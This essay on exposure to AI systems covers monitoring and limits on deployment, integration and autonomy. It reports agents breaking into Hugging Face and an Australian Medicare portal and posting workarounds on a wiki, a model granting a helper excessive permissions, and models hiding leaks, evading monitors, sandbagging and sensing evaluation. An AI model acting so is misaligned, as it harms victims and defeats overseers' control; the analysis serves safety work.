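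Misuse complicates this test because the user is part of the hazard. If a company stops anonymous users from generating voices, it may keep out some fraudsters, which lowers the hazard, but the people the remaining fraudsters might call are just as exposed as before. Limiting who can use a system reduces exposure mainly when the users, or people who depend on them, are at risk.

### Four hard cases

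Recommender systems choose which videos, products or advertisements to show people. Zanotti and colleagues use them to show that a modest hazard can create a large risk. One bad suggestion rarely does much damage, but these systems run on very popular platforms, so any problem with privacy, addiction or manipulation affects a huge number of people. If a system led one user in 10,000 into a harmful habit, that would be one person on a platform with 10,000 users and 100,000 people on a platform with a billion.

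Definitions of exposure based on potential victims or on interaction with AI both handle this case, but one based on a list of affected legal principles does not, because the list would be the same for both platforms. Zanotti and colleagues contrast recommender systems with social robots for children or older adults, which usually work in small, controlled settings. Exposure there is low, and the main concern is how vulnerable the users are.

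The residents in the water example may never have opened a chatbot, but a pumping error could still leave them without water. A definition that counts only users would exclude them. Read literally, the Delphi study's definition might exclude them too, because they don't interact with the agent, though they depend on it indirectly. The experts evidently read it more broadly. Their "affected stakeholders" include members of the public who are not necessarily direct users, and they rated this group 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly all the risks.

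Bystanders can be exposed to an AI system's effects without depending on any service that uses AI. Zanotti and colleagues observe that training and running AI models uses a great deal of energy, and that the resulting emissions could affect people anywhere. Exposure therefore has to include everyone a system's effects can reach, and the number of users is at best a rough guide to it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and run a copy, which can't then be recalled. One copy might run on a hobbyist's laptop with no connection to anything, while another sends fraudulent messages to thousands of people. The developer doesn't know how many copies there are, what they connect to or who relies on them, so nobody can give a reliable figure for the model on any of the four measures.

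Once a developer has released a model's weights, withdrawing the model from sale would do little about the copies already in circulation, much as a ban on new asbestos leaves the old asbestos in people's walls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that restricting access only works if the restriction is enforceable and no alternative route remains open. A developer that releases the weights loses most of its ability to enforce restrictions. Other people can still limit exposure in the systems they run, for instance by blocking automated accounts from a website, but they have to protect one system at a time.

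A model that a developer keeps for its own staff has few users and no customers, but it can still score highly on all four measures of exposure. The staff might use it to write code for a product with 50 million users. It might have access to the company's source code and run overnight without review, and managers might base decisions on its analysis. Even a model that only produces text can have indirect influence if people rely on its recommendations.

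Keeping a model in-house can still reduce exposure greatly, especially if it runs in isolation and nobody acts on its output without checking it. Zanotti and colleagues favour introducing new systems to a limited number of users first, though they warn that some risks appear only at scale. When a model is used in-house, an analyst also has to find out what its few users have connected it to.

### A working definition

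Exposure to an AI system means the people, property and other systems that its harmful behaviour or misuse could reach, and to what extent. It depends on who can use the system, what it connects to and how freely it acts. The four measures of exposure are the number of people the system can affect, the systems and data it can reach, the decisions that depend on it, and how long it acts unsupervised.

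Exposure to an AI system covers the people and things its actions could reach. This includes people who don't use AI, and anything the system has permission to access, even if it has never used that permission. Flaws in the model are part of the hazard, and the severity of the damage depends partly on the vulnerability of those affected. A measure lowers exposure if it limits what the system can reach, even if the system would still act just as harmfully given the same access. Once a harmful event is under way, exposure includes only what the harmful action can still reach, as with floods and tsunamis.

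## Does monitoring an AI system reduce exposure?

The strongest argument that monitoring reduces exposure is that it gives people time to stop a system, override one of its decisions or stop relying on it, each of which leaves less for the system to harm. For example, if an AI agent starts copying a company's 10,000 customer files without permission and somebody stops it after the first 1,000, it can no longer reach the other 9,000. A tsunami warning reduces exposure in the same way when people heed it and leave the shore before the wave arrives.

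In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the full version of the roadmap, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) suggest that powerful ML systems may one day need operators like those who run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, who handle dangerous systems with few catastrophes. Anomaly detectors would be crucial for such operators, and calibration would help people tell when to override a model. A doctor who sees that a diagnostic model's confidence is only 55% can order another test instead of exposing the patient to the model's guess.

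### From detection to action

Four things have to happen before a monitor saves any of the customer files. Software or a person has to detect that the copying is harmful, and an alarm has to reach somebody with the authority to intervene. That person has to decide that the alarm is real and worth interrupting the agent for. Then someone has to stop the agent before it finishes copying.

An alarm doesn't reduce exposure if nobody acts on it, however accurate the detector is. For example, if an agent starts copying 10,000 files and the alarm goes to a mailbox that nobody reads, the agent copies all of them, as it would have without a monitor.

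People on a beach can hear a tsunami siren and leave, but the customers can't remove their files and probably don't know that the agent exists. They depend on the operator to act when monitoring raises an alarm. An operator who is reluctant to interrupt profitable work may leave them exposed even if the alarm is accurate.

Operators can also see signs of a problem without understanding them. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's governance, a team at the company noticed in May 2026 that agents working on separate tasks were communicating on an improvised message board. The team didn't grasp what this meant, and two months later OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

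In another case, people at OpenAI may have acted on what they found. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had been posting on a German wiki. When its moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and researchers who studied the episode inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. That inference rests on timing, but it is plausible. If it is right, the wiki's exposure ended because OpenAI employees stopped the agents after the moderators had failed to.

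Software can take over the decision and the action, for instance when a detector triggers a fallback policy. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model, in September 2026, OpenAI said that its safeguards included "monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitoring of the model's use inside the company "pages humans who can stop workloads". Stopping activity automatically is faster than paging someone, but it means that every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

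### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's agents take 1,000,000 actions in a month, of which 10 are hazardous. A monitor detects 90% of the hazardous actions, and the staff stop 80% of the detected ones in time. The number that get through is

10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.8

| Arrangement | Share detected | Share of detected actions stopped in time | Hazardous actions that get through |
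|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | – | 10 |
| Monitor whose alarms nobody acts on | 90% | 0% | 10 |
| Starting case | 90% | 80% | 2.8 |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Perfect response | 90% | 100% | 1.0 |

Perfecting the response reduces exposure more here than perfecting the detector, because the response was weaker. Better staffing or clearer authority to stop an agent might therefore help more than further research on detection.

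The monitor also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless actions, it produces about 1,000 false alarms alongside nine real ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real because harmless actions outnumber hazardous ones by about 100,000 to one. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, staff spend about 168 hours a month checking them, roughly one person's full-time job.

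Someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms will be tempted to dismiss the next alarm without looking. This is alarm fatigue, which Hendrycks and Mazeika list as a risk to an organisation's ability to operate an AI system safely. To prevent it, Hendrycks and colleagues call for detectors that catch most hazards and seldom raise false alarms.

These two aims conflict when an operator adjusts a monitor's sensitivity. Suppose the company makes its monitor more sensitive, so that it detects 99% of hazardous actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The monitor now raises about 10,000 alarms a month, and the same staff can still check only about 1,000 of them in time. If they pick at random, they will check one real alarm on average, and they will stop that action 80% of the time. About 9.2 hazardous actions then get through, compared with 2.8 before, so the company's customers lose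 most of their protection even though the monitor detects more hazards.

In practice, the staff would prioritize alarms rather than pick them at random. Hendrycks and colleagues propose research on separating negligible anomalies from potentially hazardous ones and on tracing where an anomaly came from. Either would help the staff reach the real alarms first, but success would still depend on how well the ranking worked and how many alarms people could handle.

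How much monitoring helps also depends on how quickly the agent is stopped. If the agent in the opening example copies 100 files a minute, stopping it after ten minutes saves 9,000 of the 10,000 files, and stopping it after 100 minutes saves none. All 10,000 were exposed before the copying began, whichever monitor the company had. Monitoring with a prompt response therefore lowers exposure during an event but not before it.

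### What OpenAI reports about its monitors

OpenAI's figures for Astra are an example of these quantities. The company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last turn of each with simulated tools. A monitor rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

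The monitor rated 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) at level 3 or higher, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It rated another 13.62% of Astra's tasks, or about 7,400, at level 1 or 2. These lower flags aren't necessarily false alarms, since most misaligned behaviour is minor, such as overstating success. But anyone reading every flag would see more than 200 minor ones for each severe one. OpenAI deals with this by ranking the issues, and only the highest-priority ones page its security team.

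In one of the severe cases, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper permission to take every action available across its chat, source-control and task-system connections, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. Astra had increased exposure on its own. Someone would learn from a flag on this behaviour that the helper had too much access, but exposure would fall only when that person removed the access.

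Level 4 is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that this rating has occurred only as a false positive or in synthetic tests of the monitor. Staff who receive a level-4 alarm from ordinary use therefore have reason to doubt it, although a real one would be the most important alarm they could get.

The number of flags doesn't show how many harmful actions a monitor missed. To measure misses, OpenAI ran tests with known sabotage attempts. It told Astra to complete a coding task while also carrying out hidden sabotage, such as disabling monitoring, and then showed the monitors the record with the sabotage instruction removed. Astra almost never evaded a specially designed monitor that could read the whole record, but it sometimes kept OpenAI's production system from assigning the priority that pages the security team. Because OpenAI had told Astra to hide the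 sabotage, the test measures how well Astra can evade monitoring, not how often it would try.

Monitors often rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's "monitorability has decreased", meaning that monitors find it harder to infer what the model is doing. OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought and those that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, which sometimes left out the evidence a monitor needed or was almost empty.

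Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but part of this improvement may not last. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in encoded comments that were easy to notice. OpenAI concluded that Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding the leak, not because it was less inclined to try.

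Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought far better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was roughly 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra not to reason about a trivia question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and still answered correctly. A monitor that read only this reasoning could not have detected how the model reached its answer.

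OpenAI's overall monitorability score is also hard to convert into an estimate of protection. It multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. The monitor in the worked example would score 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.90 out of 1, although fewer than 1% of its alarms were real. A high score on a test with many positive cases doesn't mean that staff can trust the alarms when hazards are rare.

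All these results come from the developer, OpenAI, but the fall in monitorability is more credible because it is an unwelcome finding for the company to publish. It also shows that the detection rate in the worked example depends on the model as well as the monitor. If a new model lowered detection from 90% to 60% and the staff responded as well as before, 5.2 hazardous actions would get through instead of 2.8. OpenAI treats the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It warns that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

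### The Medicare portal

A 2026 break-in at an Australian government website is an example of late detection. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one government body, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the events in order, drawing on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

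| Event | Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |

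OpenAI discovered the break-in through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began this review after the attack on Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without that separate, more conspicuous incident, the break-in might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The agent broke in between about 4 and 5 in the morning. Even an alarm the next day would probably have come too late to prevent the access, and by August the intrusion was over. Late detection could still reduce exposure to further intrusions, because the flaw let anyone send instructions to the server through the public reporting interface without an account or password. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent exploited it, and the exposure ended when the agency took it offline.

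The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The portal was a standalone system for statistics, so the agent apparently could not reach the most sensitive Medicare data. Monitoring did not limit the damage, since nobody intervened during the break-in.

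OpenAI's warning also reached the agency through a poor channel. The company sent its email to an address where members of the public report security problems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said that staff looked at this inbox once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes. A daily check is an understandable way to handle a mailbox with many false alarms, but it makes a genuine warning wait with the rest. Still, the inbox cost about a day and a half, whereas 83 days passed between the break-in and the email. (The count of 84 starts from the American date of the break-in.)

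The agency could also have detected the intrusion itself. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had missed the breach. Unlike OpenAI's monitor, a monitor on the portal would have directly alerted the people who could take the portal offline.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this enabled OpenAI to tell the state government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). That is far better than 83 days, but telling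 the victim within 48 hours doesn't stop an intrusion that lasts an hour. Kwon's example also doesn't show that anyone stopped the agent before it reached the data.

The Australian government has also agreed to make AI companies report such incidents immediately. This rule might have eliminated most of the 29-day delay between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but it wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI detected the incident.

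### Inspection before release

Developers also inspect models before release, for example by scanning them for backdoors or testing whether they can carry out cyberattacks. No harmful event is under way yet, so there is nothing to stop or withdraw from, and inspection can lower exposure only if somebody uses the results to withhold or restrict the system.

Suppose two companies inspect identical models and both find that the model will attack other organisations' computers when a task is difficult. One company withholds its model and the other releases it to ten million users. The inspections were equally good, but only the first company has avoided exposing the public to the hazard.

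Inspections of Astra had mixed results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to be on by accident. The simulated targets included out-of-scope suppliers of open-source software. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the prohibited behaviour occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI made the prohibition more explicit, it occurred in 2 of 500.

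OpenAI released Astra after these tests. It cited other evaluations in which Astra followed security restrictions more reliably than Sol, and said these results made it confident in a wide release despite the decline in monitorability. The company initially limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers. The inspections may have informed this limit, but the limit itself kept those capabilities away from most users. Exposure to the model's other capabilities rose on the day of the release because many more people and systems could then come into contact with it.

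Inspections can also give false reassurance. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra over three days. At the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of samples included a statement by the model that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI found that, when told to, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without dedicated monitors detecting it. If a model did this unprompted, its developer might release it more widely than an accurate test would justify.

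A developer can automatically restrict a model's use until it has been evaluated. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that must be completed before a model can be used internally, followed by an initial period of restricted deployment. This rule lowers exposure during the evaluation, even if the evaluation finds nothing, because staff can't yet use the model in their work. Once the model passes, exposure depends on how the company uses it.

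### Where monitoring belongs in the risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika classify monitoring as a way to reduce exposure. A few lines earlier, they write that it "enables identifying hazards", which fits monitoring better. OpenAI likewise considers the main value of misalignment monitoring to be making misbehaviour more visible. In separate work, OpenAI used AI judges to search for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. The conversations had already happened, so the search didn't protect the users in them, but it could help OpenAI train a better model, which would reduce the hazard for later users.

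But hazard identification isn't a factor in the equation, so it doesn't explain which part of the risk falls.

Another option is to classify monitoring under vulnerability. This is most convincing when the people at risk do the monitoring themselves. An agency that quickly notices intruders in its network is less susceptible to damage from them, just as a smoke alarm makes a household less susceptible to damage from a fire. The argument is weaker when only the developer has a monitor. In July, OpenAI had logs of the break-in at Services Australia's portal that nobody had yet examined, and those logs did not make the portal any less vulnerable.

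Monitoring could also count as part of the ability to cope, a term in the extended equation. This fits the Medicare case, where the retrospective review came too late to prevent the access but helped the agency investigate and fix the flaw. It fits less well for a loss of control over a powerful AI system, where the ability to cope might be zero. A monitor that only helped with recovery would then be useless, but one that gave earlier warning could still be valuable.

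The most accurate option is to treat monitoring as support for every term and classify each use by what people do afterwards.

| What people do after the alarm | Part of the risk that falls |
|---|---|
| Block the agent's access to a database | Exposure |
| Stop relying on the system's output | Exposure, for those who relied on it |
| Retrain the model so that it misbehaves less | Hazard |
| Tell a website's owner, who repairs the flaw | Vulnerability |
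| Use the logs to find and restore damaged files | Ability to cope improves |
| Nothing | None |

Stopping an agent altogether is harder to classify because it seems to remove the hazard itself, whereas evacuating people from a flood does not stop the water. If the hazard is the model's tendency to misbehave, however, stopping it reduces exposure, because the model keeps that tendency and would be just as dangerous if somebody restarted it with the same access. Switching the model to a fallback policy changes its behaviour and therefore reduces the hazard.

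Hendrycks and Mazeika come close to this broader classification. They include monitoring, along with safety culture, among the systemic factors that keep operations safe, and they already allow systemic safety research to address all three terms of the equation. Treating monitoring the same way would make their scheme less tidy, since two of its four research areas would no longer correspond to a single term. Exposure would also have no research area of its own.

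## Ways to limit deployment, integration and autonomy

Deployment limits work earlier than monitoring, which protects people only after someone acts on an alarm. A developer or operator decides in advance who may use a system and for what, what it connects to (its integration), and how much it does without a person's approval (its autonomy). The table lists the main options and the measure of exposure that each mostly changes.

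| Limit | How it works | What it mostly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer starts with a few users and adds more later | People affected |
| Vetted access | Only users who pass a check get a feature | People affected, and who could misuse the system |
| Excluded uses | The developer or operator rules out certain tasks | Dependent decisions |
| Withholding | The developer doesn't release the model | All four measures, outside the company |
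| Read-only access | The agent can view data but not change it | Systems and data in reach |
| Network isolation | The operator cuts the agent's connections | Systems and data in reach |
| Separation from critical systems | The agent runs apart from systems whose failure would do most harm | Systems and data in reach |
| Approval of steps | The agent waits for a person before it acts | Unsupervised time |
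| Caps | The agent stops after a set time or amount of money | Unsupervised time, or money in reach |

### Deployment: who may use a system, and for what

The best-known staged release was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse during those months, and by the final release OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of it.

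The delay may have helped, or the danger may have been small to begin with. The delay also limited access less than OpenAI intended, because in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own model, as large as the one OpenAI was withholding.

Staged release depends on someone looking for problems between the stages. If nobody does, later users meet the same hazard a few weeks after the first ones. OpenAI defends the practice on the grounds that it allows this checking. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when the company returned an internal model to limited use by its staff, it found gaps in its controls and fixed them before giving more people access, though the staff had already been exposed to them.

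OpenAI combined several restrictions for GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. At that level, a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days.

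According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI gave most users a version of the model that helps with defensive work, such as checking code for security flaws, but refuses to create exploits. At first, only a small group of testers could use the advanced features, which OpenAI planned to offer to more defenders of computer systems through a programme called Daybreak. It also set stricter limits for accounts it considered high-risk.

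These restrictions rely partly on the model's own refusals, which sometimes fail. When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of success, somebody who tried 20 of them would get past the refusals at least once about 83% of the time. This isn't an estimate of how often attackers succeed, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also has classifiers that look for abuse. But a restriction that depends on refusals is weaker than one that removes a feature from an account.

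The cyber restrictions mostly reduce the hazard, because OpenAI's main worry about these features is misuse.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was a clearer case of reducing exposure, because the problem lay in the model's behaviour. OpenAI held this update back in late September because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An agent that exceeds its authorisation endangers customers who connect it to their files and accounts, and OpenAI's decision kept this version out of those customers' systems.

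Less than two months later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Four groups of ChatGPT subscribers and developers got access that day, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI is presumably satisfied that the new version stays within scope. Bloomberg and Mynavi News report how well it does on professional work and what it costs, but give no test results on whether it stays within scope.

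InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, both reached the critical level in cybersecurity. Astra is also OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. The company responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. It is also working to extend Daybreak, which lets verified security specialists get less restricted tools, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

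GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, a fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra in September. Cheaper models tend to attract more users and uses, so a price cut can raise exposure even when access rules stay the same.

The period of limited release has shrunk from nine months for GPT-2 to a few days for GPT-6 Astra and none for GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, which it couldn't do with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. GPT-6.2 Astra also followed a similar model that many people had been using since September. But the recent models can do far more damage than GPT-2, and a few days is very little time to discover how they behave.

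A developer or customer can also exclude particular uses. If a hospital allows a language model for letters but not for diagnosis, just as many staff may use it, but fewer important decisions depend on it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, recommends rejecting some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. Milder exclusions are harder to enforce. For example, a developer can't easily tell whether a doctor will base a diagnosis on a summary the model wrote.

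### Integration: what a system connects to

Least privilege is the basis of most limits on integration. An incident inside OpenAI shows how it limits the damage from a mistake. According to IT Brief New Zealand, an internal model found many stuck processes and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to terminate on its pod, a small unit of a computing cluster. The command timed out before it ran. If it had run, the model's permissions would have limited the damage, and an agent with wider permissions could have done more harm with the same command.

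Read-only access is a common way to apply least privilege. An accounting agent that can only read a ledger can't alter or delete entries, but it could still copy them into an email, so read-only access doesn't keep the ledger confidential.

Network isolation goes further by cutting an agent off from other computers. In September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached an outside chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access.

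The models still have to learn to browse, so OpenAI gives them stored copies of web pages to practise on, as The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes. If the isolation holds, an agent can't post on a real wiki or break into a real government portal.

Isolation can be partial. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI reduced its training systems' connections after the Hugging Face attack but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, and its own test agents later found flaws in almost all of these services.

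Operators can also separate an agent from critical systems, as the standalone design of the Medicare portal apparently did. A power company could do this on purpose by having an agent draft maintenance schedules from a copy of its data, while engineers enter the approved schedules into the control system themselves. The agent then can't switch off a power line. But a wrong schedule could still cause a blackout if the engineers didn't check it, because separation doesn't reduce how much people depend on the agent's work.

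### An office agent with fewer and fewer permissions

Stix and colleagues work through the example of an assistant that summarises and answers a person's email. They start with the stakes, which are low in their example but depend on the kind of mailbox. A malfunction in a mailbox full of newsletters is an annoyance, but a leak from another mailbox could endanger somebody's life.

The assistant starts with access to email, the calendar, the internet and the user's files. It can read, send and delete emails and download attachments. The table applies the cuts that Stix and colleagues suggest to an office worker's account, using invented numbers.

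| Cut | In reach before | In reach after | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove internet access | Any website | No websites | Online research by the assistant |
| Let it archive emails but not delete them | 20,000 emails that it could destroy | None that it could destroy | Very little |
| Limit it to one folder of files | 5,000 files | 20 files that the user put there | Time spent adding files |
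| Show it only the current email thread | 20,000 emails | 10 emails | Answers that draw on older emails |
| Show it only when the user is busy | Details of 300 appointments | Times of 300 appointments | Advice on which meeting to move |
| Block attachment downloads | Any file that a stranger sends | No attachments | Summaries of attachments |

The assistant can still summarise and answer emails, but a mistake can now affect 10 emails and 20 files instead of 20,000 emails and 5,000 files.

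The cuts also help against attackers, whom Stix and colleagues leave out of the example. Suppose a stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction to reply with the company's salary list. With its original permissions, the assistant could find the list among the user's files and attach it. After the third cut, it can't open the list unless the user has put it in the folder.

Removing internet access only partly limits the assistant's reach, because it can still email anyone in the world. Stix and colleagues mention another option, which is to have the user approve every email before it goes out. That would limit both the assistant's reach and its autonomy.

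The user also has to decide whether the assistant may ask for more permissions. Such requests are convenient when it needs an old email, but a user who always clicks "yes" will gradually restore the access they had removed. Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing the whole arrangement when circumstances change, for instance if a more capable model replaces the old one or the user starts to receive more confidential emails.

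### Autonomy: how much a system does before a person looks

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), grade agents by the role that remains for the user:

1. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent takes the lead.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent needs permission or help, for example before a risky action.
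5. An observer can watch the agent and stop it, but otherwise isn't involved.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. An operator can tightly restrict a highly capable agent or carelessly let a mediocre one run all night. The five-step scale in *Recursive Governance* is similar, but it grades agents by when a person reviews their actions.

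To estimate how much of the user's time the choice takes, suppose the email assistant takes 200 actions in an eight-hour day. It sends 40 emails, which nobody can take back, and takes 160 actions that the user can undo, such as archiving and labelling. The user spends 15 seconds approving one action and a minute on an hourly review.

| Setting | User's time per day | What can go wrong before the user looks |
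|---|---|---|
| The user approves every step | 50 minutes | Nothing, if the user checks properly |
| The user approves irreversible steps | 10 minutes | Up to 160 actions that the user can undo |
| The assistant can send 10 emails an hour, with an hourly review | 8 minutes | Up to 10 bad emails, plus some actions that the user can undo |
| The user delegates everything | None | Anything that the permissions allow |

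Few people will carefully read 200 requests a day, so requiring approval for every step is less safe than it looks. A user who approves them all without reading spends 50 minutes a day and still delegates every decision. Requiring approval only for irreversible steps saves most of that time, and the user is more likely to read 40 requests carefully than 200. Replacing deletion with archiving further reduces the number of requests, because archiving can be undone and so doesn't need approval.

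Someone or something has to identify the irreversible steps, and an agent given this task may fail. Stix and colleagues describe a case involving Operator, an agent that OpenAI had trained to ask for consent before actions such as purchases. A journalist told it only to find the cheapest eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31 without asking. In another case, an AI coding tool deleted an entire database after a user had instructed it not to change the code.

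Training and instructions reduce the hazard if they work, but the agent can still do what it isn't supposed to do. If the journalist's payment system had required his confirmation for every purchase or capped the agent's spending at $10, it would have blocked the egg purchase when the agent failed to ask him.

A spending cap doesn't prevent harmful actions that cost nothing, such as deleting a database. A time cap limits how many mistakes can build up between reviews, but one bad action can cause serious harm.

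Software can also approve or refuse an agent's actions. OpenAI has an automatic review step that does this, and it tested what Astra does after a refusal. The model could give up, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command, or exploit a poor configuration to bypass the review. OpenAI counted the last two as failures, and reports that Astra never tried to get around the review. This is encouraging, but the result comes from OpenAI's own simulated tasks. An approval step is stronger if the agent has no means of bypassing it.

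When OpenAI's monitor pauses Astra in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues, even if they had fully delegated the task. For developers who use Astra through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its own agents, provides some of the best data on how much autonomy people grant. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although a typical stretch lasted less than a minute.

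Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced a limit on autonomy with monitoring, letting the agent work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This is reasonable for a programmer who is watching the screen and can undo most changes, but less so for someone using an agent that sends payments, who might notice a mistake only after the money had gone.

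### Apollo Research's framework

Stix and colleagues use the email assistant to illustrate a broader framework for preventing loss of control, by which they mean severe events that people find difficult or impossible to contain. They distinguish three things that people can limit without changing the model. The deployment context is what a system is for and where it works. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access. Permissions are the actions it is authorised to take.

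Affordances and permissions are easy to confuse. An agent's access to a social media site is an affordance, while being allowed to post there is a permission, and the agent needs both to publish anything on the site. Stix and colleagues recommend the following steps.

| Part | Steps |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Examine the use and the setting together, and decide whether they are high-stakes. Then assess whether a failure could spread through connected systems, including those without AI. |
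| Affordances | Ask whether the task needs the affordance. Consider every action it would make possible and the possible harm, and restrict it through permissions. Allow for the chance that a future system will manipulate users into granting more. |
| Permissions | Grant the minimum that the task requires. Weigh the benefits of each permission against the loss of human oversight. Allow for the same kind of manipulation. |

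The stakes of deploying an AI system depend on both its use and its setting. An army could use one AI system to transcribe archived documents and another to select targets, and only the second use would be high-stakes. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and if complexity or lack of time would help it spread. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development.

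They suggest using threat modelling (working out in advance how things could go wrong) and red teaming (having people attack the system on purpose) to look for failures that could spread. The next step in their checklist is to decide whether to reject the deployment because the remaining risks outweigh the benefits. They recommend repeating the steps at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

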